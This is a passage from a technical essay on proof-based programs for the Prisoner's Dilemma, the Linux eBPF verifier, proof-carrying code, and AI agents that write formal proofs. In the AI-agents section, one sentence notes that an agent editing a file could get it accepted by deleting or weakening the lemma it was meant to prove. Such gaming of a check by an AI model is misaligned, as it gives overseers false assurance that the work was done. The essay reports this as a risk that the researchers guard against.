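A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so reasoning about it requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Andrew Critch published one in 2019. Here $\Box_k\varphi$ means "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters", and $p[k]$ is a statement about the number $k$, such as "two DupocBots with budget $k$ cooperate". If the system proves that, for every $k$ above some number, $\Box_k\,p[k] \to p[k]$, then there is a threshold above which $p[k]$ always has a proof of at most $k$ characters.

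The proof of $p[k]$ fits because most of it is the same for every $k$. The system proves a general statement once and then applies it to a particular $k$, which adds characters roughly in proportion to the number of digits in $k$. If the general proof took a million characters and each binary digit of $k$ added 50, a budget of 1,001,000 characters would be enough.

Below the threshold, the programs fall back on their default moves. With a budget of ten characters, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because stating the claim takes more than ten characters. CupodBot with the same budget cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. With a budget of a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues put at around 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects. The self-play theorems show that a threshold exists but don't calculate it.

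The bounded theorem also needs line 3 of the proof above to hold without making proofs too long. Critch and colleagues assume that if a proof has $n$ characters, another proof of length proportional to $n$ can verify it. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own system, where the length of the verifying proof can grow as a polynomial of degree 16 in $n$. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are tiny compared with $k$.

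### PrudentBot

FairBot scores 3 against CooperateBot, although it could score 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot doesn't defect against DefectBot, so a sound system can't prove that it does. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and no program can exploit it.

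The stronger system is necessary because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects in that match because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA does prove that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA+1 can do and PA can't. The same applies to PrudentBot's match with DefectBot, so a PrudentBot that used only PA would never find the proof it needs about its own copy, and the two copies would defect against each other.

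It is debatable whether a program *should* exploit CooperateBot, an opponent that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. If the player did care about the opponent's welfare, the payoffs would be different and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This reply seems mathematically sound, but people still have to decide which opponents' welfare should count.

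### Outcomes that a computer can work out

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't one, because it treats programs with different texts differently even when they provably behave alike.

A computer can work out the result of any match between two modal agents. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the agents come from a restricted class. The method works through a series of levels, starting at level 0, where every statement of the form "PA proves $\varphi$" counts as true. At each later level, such a statement counts as true if $\varphi$ was true at all earlier levels. The moves computed at each level eventually stop changing, and these final moves are the ones the agents make.

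When FairBot plays DefectBot, the statement "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" counts as true by default at level 0, so FairBot's entry is C. Because DefectBot defects at level 0, the statement is false from level 1 on, and FairBot's entry is D at those levels. Each row of the table shows the moves of the program named first.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
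| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |

The levels also show how strong a system each proof requires. PA is enough for a result that holds at every level. FairBot's defection against DefectBot holds from level 1 up, so proving it requires PA+1. Proving PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot requires PA+2, which also assumes that PA+1 is consistent. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that a finite number of these added consistency assumptions is enough to settle every match between the agents they define. They also wrote a program that calculates the outcomes, and Critch and colleagues describe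 it as fast enough for tournaments among dozens of agents.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program, DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that checks only how its opponent plays against it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot finds that proof and cooperates back. In that case, the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with it.

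These calculations assume agents with unlimited time to search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues claimed that all their theorems also hold for agents with limited time. Critch and colleagues were less sure and listed a bounded PrudentBot among their ten open problems.

### A failed search and a proof that nothing exists

When DupocBot's search fails, there is no proof of at most $k$ characters that the opponent cooperates. If the proof system is sound, a proof that the opponent defects, or a proof that the search must fail, guarantees that the search fails. But a failed search doesn't guarantee that either of those proofs exists within $k$ characters.

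Duclaux and colleagues show that a claim about what a program will do can be true even though no proof of it fits in the program's search budget. Their example, AntiBot, searches within its budget for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved a false statement, which a sound system cannot do. So no such proof fits in the budget, and AntiBot defects.

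If a particular search fails, the system can always prove it, because there are only finitely many texts to rule out. But a proof that lists them all would be astronomically long, and nobody knows how much shorter a proof could be. That depends on how many symbols a system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length $n$ or less. Logicians have shown that it needs at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$, but they don't know whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

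CupodTrollBot cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent's text is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot that search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most $k$ symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which also covers proofs of up to $k$ symbols, fails. If such a proof exists, both players get 3. Otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

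The bounded PrudentBot has the same difficulty. It can be written down, so it exists, but it cooperates with its own copy only if it can prove that the copy defects against DefectBot, and the copy defects because one of its searches fails. The unlimited PrudentBot solved this by using PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the bounded version has no stronger system to use, only a larger budget. Whether two bounded PrudentBots with the same budget cooperate is therefore still open, as is the result of PrudentBot against DupocBot.

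### Exchanging the two moves

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They could almost prove it by symmetry. Swapping C and D in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, which suggests that the two make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. But the swap does not change the proof system inside the two programs, and nothing guaranteed that this system was symmetric between C and D.

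Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by choosing a proof system that does. It consists of Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, $c_C$ and $c_D$, for the two moves, and one extra axiom:

$$(c_C = 0 \wedge c_D = 1) \vee (c_C = 1 \wedge c_D = 0).$$

The axiom specifies that one of $c_C$ and $c_D$ stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which. The version with the two symbols exchanged is also an axiom. Exchanging $c_C$ and $c_D$ throughout a valid proof therefore keeps every step valid and leaves the proof's length in symbols unchanged, so a statement has a proof within the budget exactly when its exchanged version does.

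Exchanging the two symbols must also exchange the programs' names in the statements. An ordinary number standing for DupocBot's code would stay the same, so the statement would still be about DupocBot when it should now be about CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build the names out of $c_C$ and $c_D$, so that exchanging the symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

With this in place, DupocBot's search succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does, so the two make opposite moves. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, so for every value of $k$ it defects and gets 5, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Both searches fail, even though each program is looking for a proof of what the other actually does.

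The result holds for this proof system. The proof would fail in a system that writes 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, though the outcome might well be the same.

### A program that never cooperates

Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects". They label its match with CooperateBot an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough $k$, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

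The mistake comes from the word "if". In formal logic, "if I cooperate, then you defect" is automatically true when I don't cooperate. Let $p$ be "DIMCID defects" and $q$ be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of the "if" statement, which is equivalent to "$p$ or $q$". Adding a few symbols to a proof of $p$ turns it into a proof of "$p$ or $q$", so a proof that DIMCID defects makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore defects whatever the opponent does. This also answered an open problem about DIMCID's match with DupocBot, in which both defect.

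The similar program CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's, doesn't have this problem. This implication is true whenever CIMCIC defects, so a proof that CIMCIC cooperates doesn't help prove it. CIMCIC cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot, and no opponent can exploit it.

Three experts in the field got an "easy" example wrong, and nearly everyone who guessed how DupocBot would play against itself was also wrong. Anyone submitting such a program should probably not rely on intuition about how it will behave.

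### The theory in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues put these results into Lean partly because such arguments are easy to get wrong by hand. An earlier Lean library by A. M. Berns covers modal agents whose proofs can be any length. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, theirs is the first library to track proof lengths. More than half of its lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs using proofs of bounded length, which Critch and colleagues had assumed.

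The library contains a theorem for every match among twelve programs. Of the 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, 69 have a definite result. The other nine depend on the open problem about failed searches, and for those Lean checks a statement of the result in either case. Each theorem is stated for every budget if it rests on soundness alone, or only for budgets above a threshold if it requires some proof to exist.

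Lean checks proofs about what the programs' searches would find. It never runs the searches themselves, because they would take far too long. A reader still has to check the definitions, including the unusual way of naming programs.

### Costs and dependencies

In the code that Critch and colleagues give, DupocBot's search for a proof would take too long to be practical. The program tries texts in order, using Python's 100 printable characters. There are $100^{50} = 10^{100}$ texts of just 50 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer. Critch and colleagues say that the order of the search doesn't affect their theorems. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

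That reply works when somebody already has the proof, but it doesn't help against DefectBot, where there is no proof to find. DupocBot can give up early in that case because it then defects, so it still never cooperates without a proof. CupodBot can't safely do the same, because it would then cooperate with a possible defector. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots with a smarter search could finish a match and cooperate on an ordinary computer, but the Lean library doesn't test this.

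Barasz and colleagues show that the two players don't have to use the same proof system. It is enough for their systems to share a core in which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove that both systems contain it. Two FairBots can cooperate even when their systems contradict each other, for example when one uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

Players with such mismatched proof systems may still cooperate, but the one with the false axiom can be exploited. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction will always defect, because PA is consistent. The FairBot with the false axiom nevertheless "proves" that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0 points. A player therefore needs to be more careful about its own proof system than about its opponent's.

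DupocBot's choice also depends on how its opponent is written. It cooperates only if it can prove within its budget that the opponent will cooperate, so it defects against cooperative programs whose code is too hard to analyze. For example, if an opponent cooperates only after checking Fermat's Last Theorem for all numbers up to a billion, the obvious proofs that it cooperates are very long. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it gives other players a reason to write programs that are easy to verify. That only helps if the other players know about DupocBot in time and can write such programs.

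Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even with perfect proofs. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria among eight programs with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, allowing players to choose among the programs at random. The equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate always, never, or with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. In the study's simulated populations, the cooperative group usually prevailed.

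No program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, because both defect against DefectBot. They don't expect such a program to arise naturally. They see a harder problem in games with several good outcomes, where players prefer different ones. Programs like FairBot can make an agreement safe to keep, but they don't help the players choose one.

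## Who supplies the proof: the host's checker or the submitter

DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will, has to search for that proof itself, and the search takes far too long. If the opposing player submitted a proof along with the program, DupocBot would only have to check the proof. Other hosts that accept programs from strangers can likewise either analyse each program themselves or ask the submitter for a proof. Linux takes the first approach, and researchers have recently built versions of Linux that combine the two.

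### How Linux checks a program before running it

Code in the kernel, the core of an operating system, can access all of the machine's memory, so a single stray write can crash the computer. Linux still lets administrators load their own programs into the kernel, through a system called eBPF, to balance network traffic, block attacks or trace what other software is doing. A component called the verifier first analyses each program and accepts or rejects it. The kernel translates accepted programs into machine instructions and runs them at full speed.

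According to Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, the verifier aims to show that a program:

- reads and writes only memory that the kernel has given it;
- treats each piece of data as the type it really is;
- releases every lock or other resource it takes;
- terminates;
- never performs an undefined operation, such as dividing by zero;
- never overflows the kernel's small, fixed-size stack.

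Termination is a liveness property, but the verifier establishes it by limiting how many instructions it will follow, which works much like a deadline.

None of these properties concerns what the program is for, so the verifier would accept a firewall that blocks all traffic, or an eBPF version of the Prisoner's Dilemma program with the hidden 20-move trigger. Jia and colleagues describe the verifier's safety model as non-adversarial, because only trusted users with full privileges load these programs and the purpose is to keep their mistakes from crashing the machine. A host that accepts programs from strangers needs more protection than this verifier provides.

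### Ranges in place of values

The verifier can't run a program on every possible input, so it works through the instructions with ranges of values in place of actual values, a technique called abstract interpretation. As Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues describe in *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, it records the lowest and highest values that each register, one of the processor's small storage slots, might hold. It keeps four such ranges for each register, because a program can read the same bits as a signed or an unsigned number and can use all 64 of them or only 32. It also records which individual bits are certain.

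Each kind of instruction has a rule for computing the new range. For example, if $x$ lies in $[l_1, u_1]$ and $y$ lies in $[l_2, u_2]$, then $x - y$ lies in $[l_1 - u_2,\ u_1 - l_2]$. If the subtraction might overflow, the verifier uses the full range of 64-bit numbers instead.

The analysis is sound only if the range contains every value that could occur. The range may also include values that can't occur, and sometimes it has to. For example, the bitwise AND of two numbers keeps only the bits that are 1 in both. If $x$ is between 142 and 145 and $y$ is between 13 and 15, the result can only be 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 or 15. The smallest range that covers these is 0 to 15, which includes ten values that never occur. Checking only the ends of the two input ranges would give 1 to 14, which misses 0 and 15 and could let an unsafe program through.

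When the program reaches a branch, such as "if $x$ is negative, stop", the verifier follows each path separately and narrows the ranges to match. On the path where the program continues, the verifier records that $x$ is at least 0.

Following a program's paths separately preserves some of the relations between variables. Suppose a program plays Tit for Tat and counts the opponent's lead. If the analysis merged the paths after each round, it would lose the link between the lead and the program's next move. The invariant in the earlier proof relied on that link, and without it the analysis's upper bound on the lead would rise by 5 every round. Following the paths separately keeps each lead paired with the right move. The analysis can also stop following a path that reaches a state it has already checked, so the number of paths doesn't have to double every round.

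### A safe program that the verifier rejects

Separate paths don't help when the relation is between two quantities on the same path. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a program writes two records, one after the other, into a buffer of 800 bytes. In simplified form:

```c
used = write_record(buffer, 800);          // writes at most 800 bytes, returns how many
if (used < 0) return 0;                    // a negative value means an error
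write_record(buffer + used, 800 - used);   // fills the space that is left
```

The second record starts at byte `used` and takes up at most `800 - used` bytes, so it can't go past the end of the buffer. The verifier computes the following:

| Quantity | Verifier's range | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the second record | 0 to 800 | `used` |
| Its maximum length | 0 to 800 | `800 - used` |
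| The furthest it can reach | 0 to 1,600 | 800 |

The first two ranges are each as tight as possible. But the verifier does not track that one quantity is 800 minus the other, so when it adds the ranges, it has to allow for a record that starts at byte 800 and is 800 bytes long. It therefore rejects the program.

Some kinds of abstract interpretation do track relations like this one. Cai and colleagues consider them impractical inside the kernel, because they run slowly and add a lot of code that everyone would have to trust.

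### How often safe programs fail

Jia and colleagues searched the development histories of three popular eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran. They found 72 changes that developers had made because the verifier rejected a safe program.

| Workaround | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeds the verifier's limits | 27 | A cache that needed two programs became seven |
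| Steering the compiler | 22 | Assembly code that stops the compiler from copying a pointer as a 32-bit number |
| Rewriting code so that the verifier keeps track of a value | 15 | Two calls to the same check in place of one shared path |
| Avoiding bugs in the verifier | 9 | Code that works around a bug still present in some kernel versions |
| Rewriting standard functions | 1 | A new version of the usual memory-copying function |

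(The cases add up to 74, apparently because they include two from other projects.)

Many of these problems arise because the verifier analyses bytecode, the low-level form that the compiler produces, while developers write in C or Rust. Even a correct compiler optimisation can remove a detail that the verifier relies on. Jia and colleagues report that many eBPF programs pass only at one optimisation setting.

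The 72 changes don't show how common false rejections are, because the researchers went looking for them. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gathered 936 reports of rejected programs and reproduced 235 of the rejections on a single kernel version. In 191 cases the developer's fix changed the program's source, and the study counts these as bugs in the program, such as a missing bounds check. In the other 44 cases, or 19%, the source was correct and the problem was in the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

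That 19% may understate the share of false rejections. Many of the workarounds in the table above changed the source of a safe program, so a study that sorts cases by where the fix was made could count some of these as bugs. On the other hand, the reports include some of the kernel's own tests, some of which contain bad programs on purpose. Neither study gives a rate for everyday use.

When the verifier rejects a program, its error messages are often little help. In 47% of the cases, it returned only the general error code for an invalid argument. The most common message in the logs appeared in 28 cases, which had nine different root causes. Zheng and colleagues also gave rejected programs and their logs to three language models, which repaired between 0 and 28 of 75 programs at the first attempt. When the models instead received a diagnosis of where the program had lost the fact that the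 verifier needed, they repaired between 8 and 38. The largest model of reported size has 27 billion parameters, so today's strongest models might do much better.

### The case against verification in the kernel

*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that the eBPF verifier has become a liability. It is complex enough to have many bugs and vulnerabilities. Kernel developers have also worked around its limits by adding helper functions, which are kernel functions that an eBPF program can call. The verifier doesn't analyse the code inside these helpers, so its safety guarantee doesn't cover them.

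The proposed alternative is to write kernel programs in safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler rejects code that could misuse memory. Jia and colleagues built such a system, called Rex. The compiler checks memory and type safety, and a small runtime handles properties that are hard to establish before a program runs. The runtime uses a watchdog timer to stop programs that run too long, monitors the stack, and releases a program's resources if it fails. Jia and colleagues report that Rex programs run about as fast as eBPF ones.

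This moves the static analysis into the compiler, where programmers get errors about the code they wrote. The argument therefore seems to support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests, that a second analysis of the compiled code is a poor arrangement. The alternative also has drawbacks, because the host has to trust the Rust compiler and the runtime, everyone has to write in a safe language, and some faults that the verifier would have caught before loading now stop the program while it runs.

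Sun and Su (2025), in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, take a middle course by enforcing the verifier's approximations while the program runs. Their prototype cuts trusted code by a factor of 4.5 and slows programs by 1.2% on average.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

In 1997, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described a way to leave the hard part of the work to the submitter:

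1. The host publishes a safety policy. This specifies which operations a program may perform and under what conditions, what will be true when the program starts, and what must be true when it finishes.
2. The submitter combines the program with the policy to compute a formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The submitter proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
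4. The host computes the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.
5. If the check succeeds, the host can run the program as often as it likes without monitoring it.

The host repeats the computation in step 4 because a dishonest submitter could otherwise send a valid proof of some easier formula.

The computation works backwards through the program. Suppose the policy allows a program to write $n$ bytes at offset $o$ only if $o \ge 0$, $n \ge 0$ and $o + n \le 800$. For the second record in the buffer example, with $u$ for `used`, the offset is $u$ and the length is $800 - u$. Substituting these gives three requirements: $u \ge 0$, $800 - u \ge 0$ and $u + (800 - u) \le 800$. Going back one line, the program reaches the write only if $u \ge 0$. Going back another, the function that wrote the first record never returns more than 800. The formula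 for the second write is therefore

$$\forall u:\ (u \le 800 \wedge u \ge 0) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(u \ge 0 \,\wedge\, 800 - u \ge 0 \,\wedge\, u + (800 - u) \le 800\bigr).$$

This is easy to prove because the two $u$'s in the last part cancel. The verifier lost the relation when it replaced $800 - u$ with a range, while substitution keeps the whole expression.

Working backwards around a loop would never end, so the submitter has to supply an invariant for each loop, and the formula then includes the claim that the invariant holds. Necula's main example is a hand-optimised assembly program that adds up the numbers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. The proof shows that the program reads only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. It doesn't show that the program finishes or that the sum is right, because the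 policy requires neither.

If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way to the host, the check will usually fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The host therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or which compiler they used, but it does need to trust its own policy, the code that computes the formula and the proof checker.

Lee (1996) described an earlier trial with packet filters, small programs that decide which network traffic to let through, and reported "acceptably small binaries and low validation times". A third of each file was a table that grew with the number of different proof rules in use. Finding the proofs was harder, and proof-carrying code doesn't make that easier. It only moves the work from every host that receives the program to the submitter, who has to do it once.

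### Proofs only where the host's analysis fails

Sun (2025) proposes a set of Linux kernel patches, *bpf*, that add proofs to the eBPF verifier without replacing its analysis. Under this design, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), most programs never need a proof. The kernel requests one only when the value ranges it computes are too coarse to show that an operation is safe.

In the buffer example, the verifier stops at the second write. BCF goes back over the instructions that led there, and this time it records exact expressions instead of ranges. It then writes down what would have to be true for the write to go wrong:

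$$0 \le u \le 800 \;\wedge\; u + (800 - u) > 800.$$

The kernel sends this condition to an outside program that runs an automatic solver called cvc5. The solver looks for a proof that no value of $u$ satisfies the condition. If it finds one, the kernel checks the proof, corrects its range and carries on with the analysis. The proof for this example has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

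The same method can show that a program never takes a certain path. In Sun's example, a program turns a random number into $-1$ if it is negative and 0 otherwise, then takes the bitwise AND with $-134$. The result can only be $-134$ or 0. One path through the program requires the result to be $-136$, so no run takes it. But $-136$ is consistent with the ranges and known bits that the verifier recorded, so the verifier follows the path, finds an error there and rejects the program. The proof that the path is impossible has 715 steps and is about 17 kilobytes long.

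With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 (79%) of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked even the largest in no more than about 3 seconds. The 512 programs are known problem cases, so the result doesn't show how many everyday programs would benefit.

The kernel doesn't need to trust solvers like cvc5, which have more than 500,000 lines of code. It does need to trust the new code that records the expressions and a proof checker of about 5,000 lines, in which Cai and colleagues later found 13 bugs.

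BCF has to pause while the program is loading and wait for a solver. Cai and colleagues describe a variant, Proof-Carrying BPF, in which the compiler prepares the proofs beforehand. It runs a copy of the verifier, finds where the kernel will need a proof, and puts the proofs in the program file. This is closer to Necula's original scheme, and the machine that loads the program doesn't need a solver. However, the copy presumably has to match the kernel's verifier closely, or the proofs will be for conditions that the kernel never generates.

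Sun also suggests that submitters could eventually supply the facts that hold at each point in a loop. The kernel currently has to work these out by following the loop until no new states appear. If it received them with the program, it could analyse each block of code once per supplied state and check that the results stay within the submitter's claims. The supplied facts would then serve the same purpose as Necula's loop invariants.

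| Approach | Who finds the argument | What the host trusts | Why a safe program may still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | The host | The verifier | Its ranges are too coarse, or the program exceeds its limits |
| Rex | The compiler, with checks at run time | The Rust compiler and Rex's runtime | It uses code outside safe Rust, or runs too long |
| Proof-carrying code | The submitter | The policy, the formula generator and the proof checker | The submitter can't find a proof |
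| BCF | The host first, then a solver outside the kernel | The verifier, the expression tracking and the proof checker | It exceeds the verifier's limits, or the solver finds no proof |

### Proofs written by AI agents

A solver like cvc5 can handle many conditions about a few machine numbers, but proofs about what a whole program computes have usually needed experts. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 22 person-years. The proof of the CompCert compiler took 6 person-years and 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler.

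Tu and colleagues built AutoRocq, an agent that uses the language model GPT-4.1 to write proofs for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). The agent proposes one step at a time, reads Rocq's error messages, and searches the library for useful lemmas (smaller theorems used in larger proofs). In one case it proved that a variable equals 10, given that its square is at least 100 and that it lies between −9 and 10. It succeeded in 157 seconds after 48 failed steps, while an expert took 20 minutes on the same proof.

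Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used a simpler method with a stronger model. Their system, Aria, gives each lemma to a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7, which writes the proof with no set method. The proof assistant checks the result and returns any error message to the agent, which tries again, up to 30 times. They tested Aria mainly on Iris, a framework for proving that programs with several threads and shared memory work correctly.

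| System | Lemmas | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRocq | From 131 short C programs | 198 of 641 (31%) |
| AutoRocq | From mathematical libraries | 824 of 1,717 (48%) |
| AutoRocq | About functions in the Linux kernel | 12 of 60 (20%), or 18 with help from an automatic prover |
| Aria | The core of Iris | 4,257 of 4,257 |
| Aria | About Rust's standard libraries | 217 of 217 |
| Aria | From a library on regular languages | 318 of 318 |
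| Aria | From Iris's unfinished translation into Lean | 72 of 72 |

The two systems attempted different lemmas, so their results in the table aren't directly comparable. On the regular-language library, though, earlier systems had proved barely one lemma in eight. AutoRocq's 31% may also understate its ability, because some of the lemmas about C programs may be false. Those lemmas depend partly on loop invariants that a language model guessed and the researchers tested but didn't prove.

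Aria earned its perfect scores on a narrower task than verifying a program from scratch. Experts had already written the definitions and stated every lemma, and the agent only had to replace proofs that the researchers had removed. Choosing the right lemmas is a large part of the work in a big verification project. The agent may also have seen the published Iris proofs in training, but memorization probably doesn't explain most of the result. Kan and colleagues say that its proofs differ from the published ones except in trivial cases, and the 72 Lean lemmas had no published Lean proofs, although Iris contains Coq versions of the same material.

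Kan and colleagues also had to check the lemmas, not only the proofs. An agent that can edit the whole file can get it accepted by deleting or weakening a lemma, so Aria confirms after each attempt that the original lemma is still there.

In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence (2026) reported that its agent, Aleph, outscored its rivals on two software verification benchmarks, solving all of Verina and 94% of VeriSoftBench, against 69% for Harmonic's Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The company says Verina's authors independently confirmed the first result, but it does not claim the same for the second.

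These results matter for proof-carrying code because a submitter's failed attempts use none of the host's resources. AutoRocq spent about $1.22 per proved lemma, and Aria took about five minutes per lemma on the core of Iris. A submitter's task is also easier in one respect than these benchmarks, which fix what the agent must prove. A submitter who can't prove that a program meets the policy can write a different program. Language models can probably now write game programs with proofs of simple properties such as "never defects first", but none of these studies tried it.

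### Agents that exchange code

Adam Chlipala, a former doctoral student of Necula's, argues in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* that AI agents could use such proofs to trade skills, meaning software modules that give an agent new abilities. He imagines a market in which agents sell their best modules even to competitors who have good reason to distrust them.

Digital signatures establish who sent a module but not whether it is safe. Chlipala mentions a real case in which the new maintainer of a popular JavaScript package added a vulnerability that appeared only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. Like the 20-move trigger, it would probably have escaped ordinary tests, and a valid signature would not have revealed it.

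He distinguishes three guarantees a buyer might want. *Functional correctness* means that the module computes exactly what the specification requires. *Isolation* means that it doesn't interfere with the rest of the buyer's system. *Side-channel security* means that it doesn't leak secrets indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run. A sandbox, which confines a program while it runs, can provide isolation, but it can't establish that the module is functionally correct, and it usually can't prevent indirect leaks.

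Isolation looks like the easiest guarantee to use between strangers, because a buyer can write one policy and apply it to every module. The eBPF verifier already works roughly this way. To verify functional correctness, the buyer has to define the skill precisely before buying it. That is feasible for sorting or encryption but much harder for negotiation. Chlipala warns that choosing the right specification is still hard.

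The buyer also has to know whether the proof covers the module's source code or the compiled program. If it covers only the source code, a faulty compiler can still produce an unsafe program. Chlipala describes two remedies: a compiler proved correct, such as CompCert, or a compiler that translates the proof along with the code, so that the buyer can check the compiled program directly.

Program games add a timing problem. A proof that a program never defects first covers every opponent, so the submitter can attach it in advance. But a proof that the program cooperates with a particular opponent may depend on that opponent's text, which the submitter may not have seen yet. The host could solve this by collecting both programs first and then requesting the proofs it needs, as BCF does. DupocBot could then try the supplied proof first without changing its move.

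Relying on the submitter to supply the proof wouldn't work for CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. A player who plans to defect has no reason to supply that proof, so CupodBot would still have to do the search itself.

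## When the proved property is not the one that was wanted

A submitter can prove only that a program meets a written specification. If the specification leaves out something the host cares about, a program the host would never have wanted can still come with a valid proof. This happens easily even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only two moves.

### Bad programs that pass

Suppose a host wants cooperative programs that are hard to exploit, and starts with the bound from the Tit for Tat proof, "never trails by more than 5 points". A program that always defects meets this specification, because it gets at least as many points as its opponent in every round and so never trails.

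Adding "never defects first" excludes that program but still allows Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects in every later round. Grim Trigger falls 5 points behind in the round of that first defection and can't fall further behind after that. An opponent who defects by mistake in round 10 of a 200-round match gets at most 1 point in each of the remaining 190 rounds.

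The host could also require that a program never defect in the round right after the opponent cooperated.

| Program | Never trails by more than 5 | Never defects first | Never defects right after the opponent cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Yes | No | No |
| Grim Trigger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tit for Tat with the hidden 20-move trigger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always cooperates | No | Yes | Yes |
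| Tit for Tat | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Tit for Tat's behaviour meets all three requirements. A program that never defects first must cooperate in round 1. Suppose it has behaved like Tit for Tat up to some later round. If the opponent has just cooperated, the program must cooperate to meet the third requirement. If the opponent has just defected, the opponent is exactly 5 points ahead, by the invariant from the original proof. Cooperating now would let the opponent defect again and lead by 10, so the program must defect to meet the first requirement.

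### Moves that go wrong

The bound on Tit for Tat's losses also assumes that the game carries out whatever move the program chose, which is easy to overlook. In the Lean version, this assumption enters through the function `lead`, which counts points using the move that `titForTat` returns. The assumption would fail if each of Tit for Tat's moves had a 1% chance of coming out as the opposite move, for example because a message got garbled.

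If Tit for Tat is 5 points behind and an error turns its next defection into cooperation while the opponent defects, it falls 10 points behind. Against a program that always defects, every such error puts it another 5 points behind. It finishes a 200-round match 14.9 points behind on average, and it breaks the bound at some point in about 86% of matches. The theorem is still true and Lean still accepts the proof, but it describes a game in which moves never go wrong.

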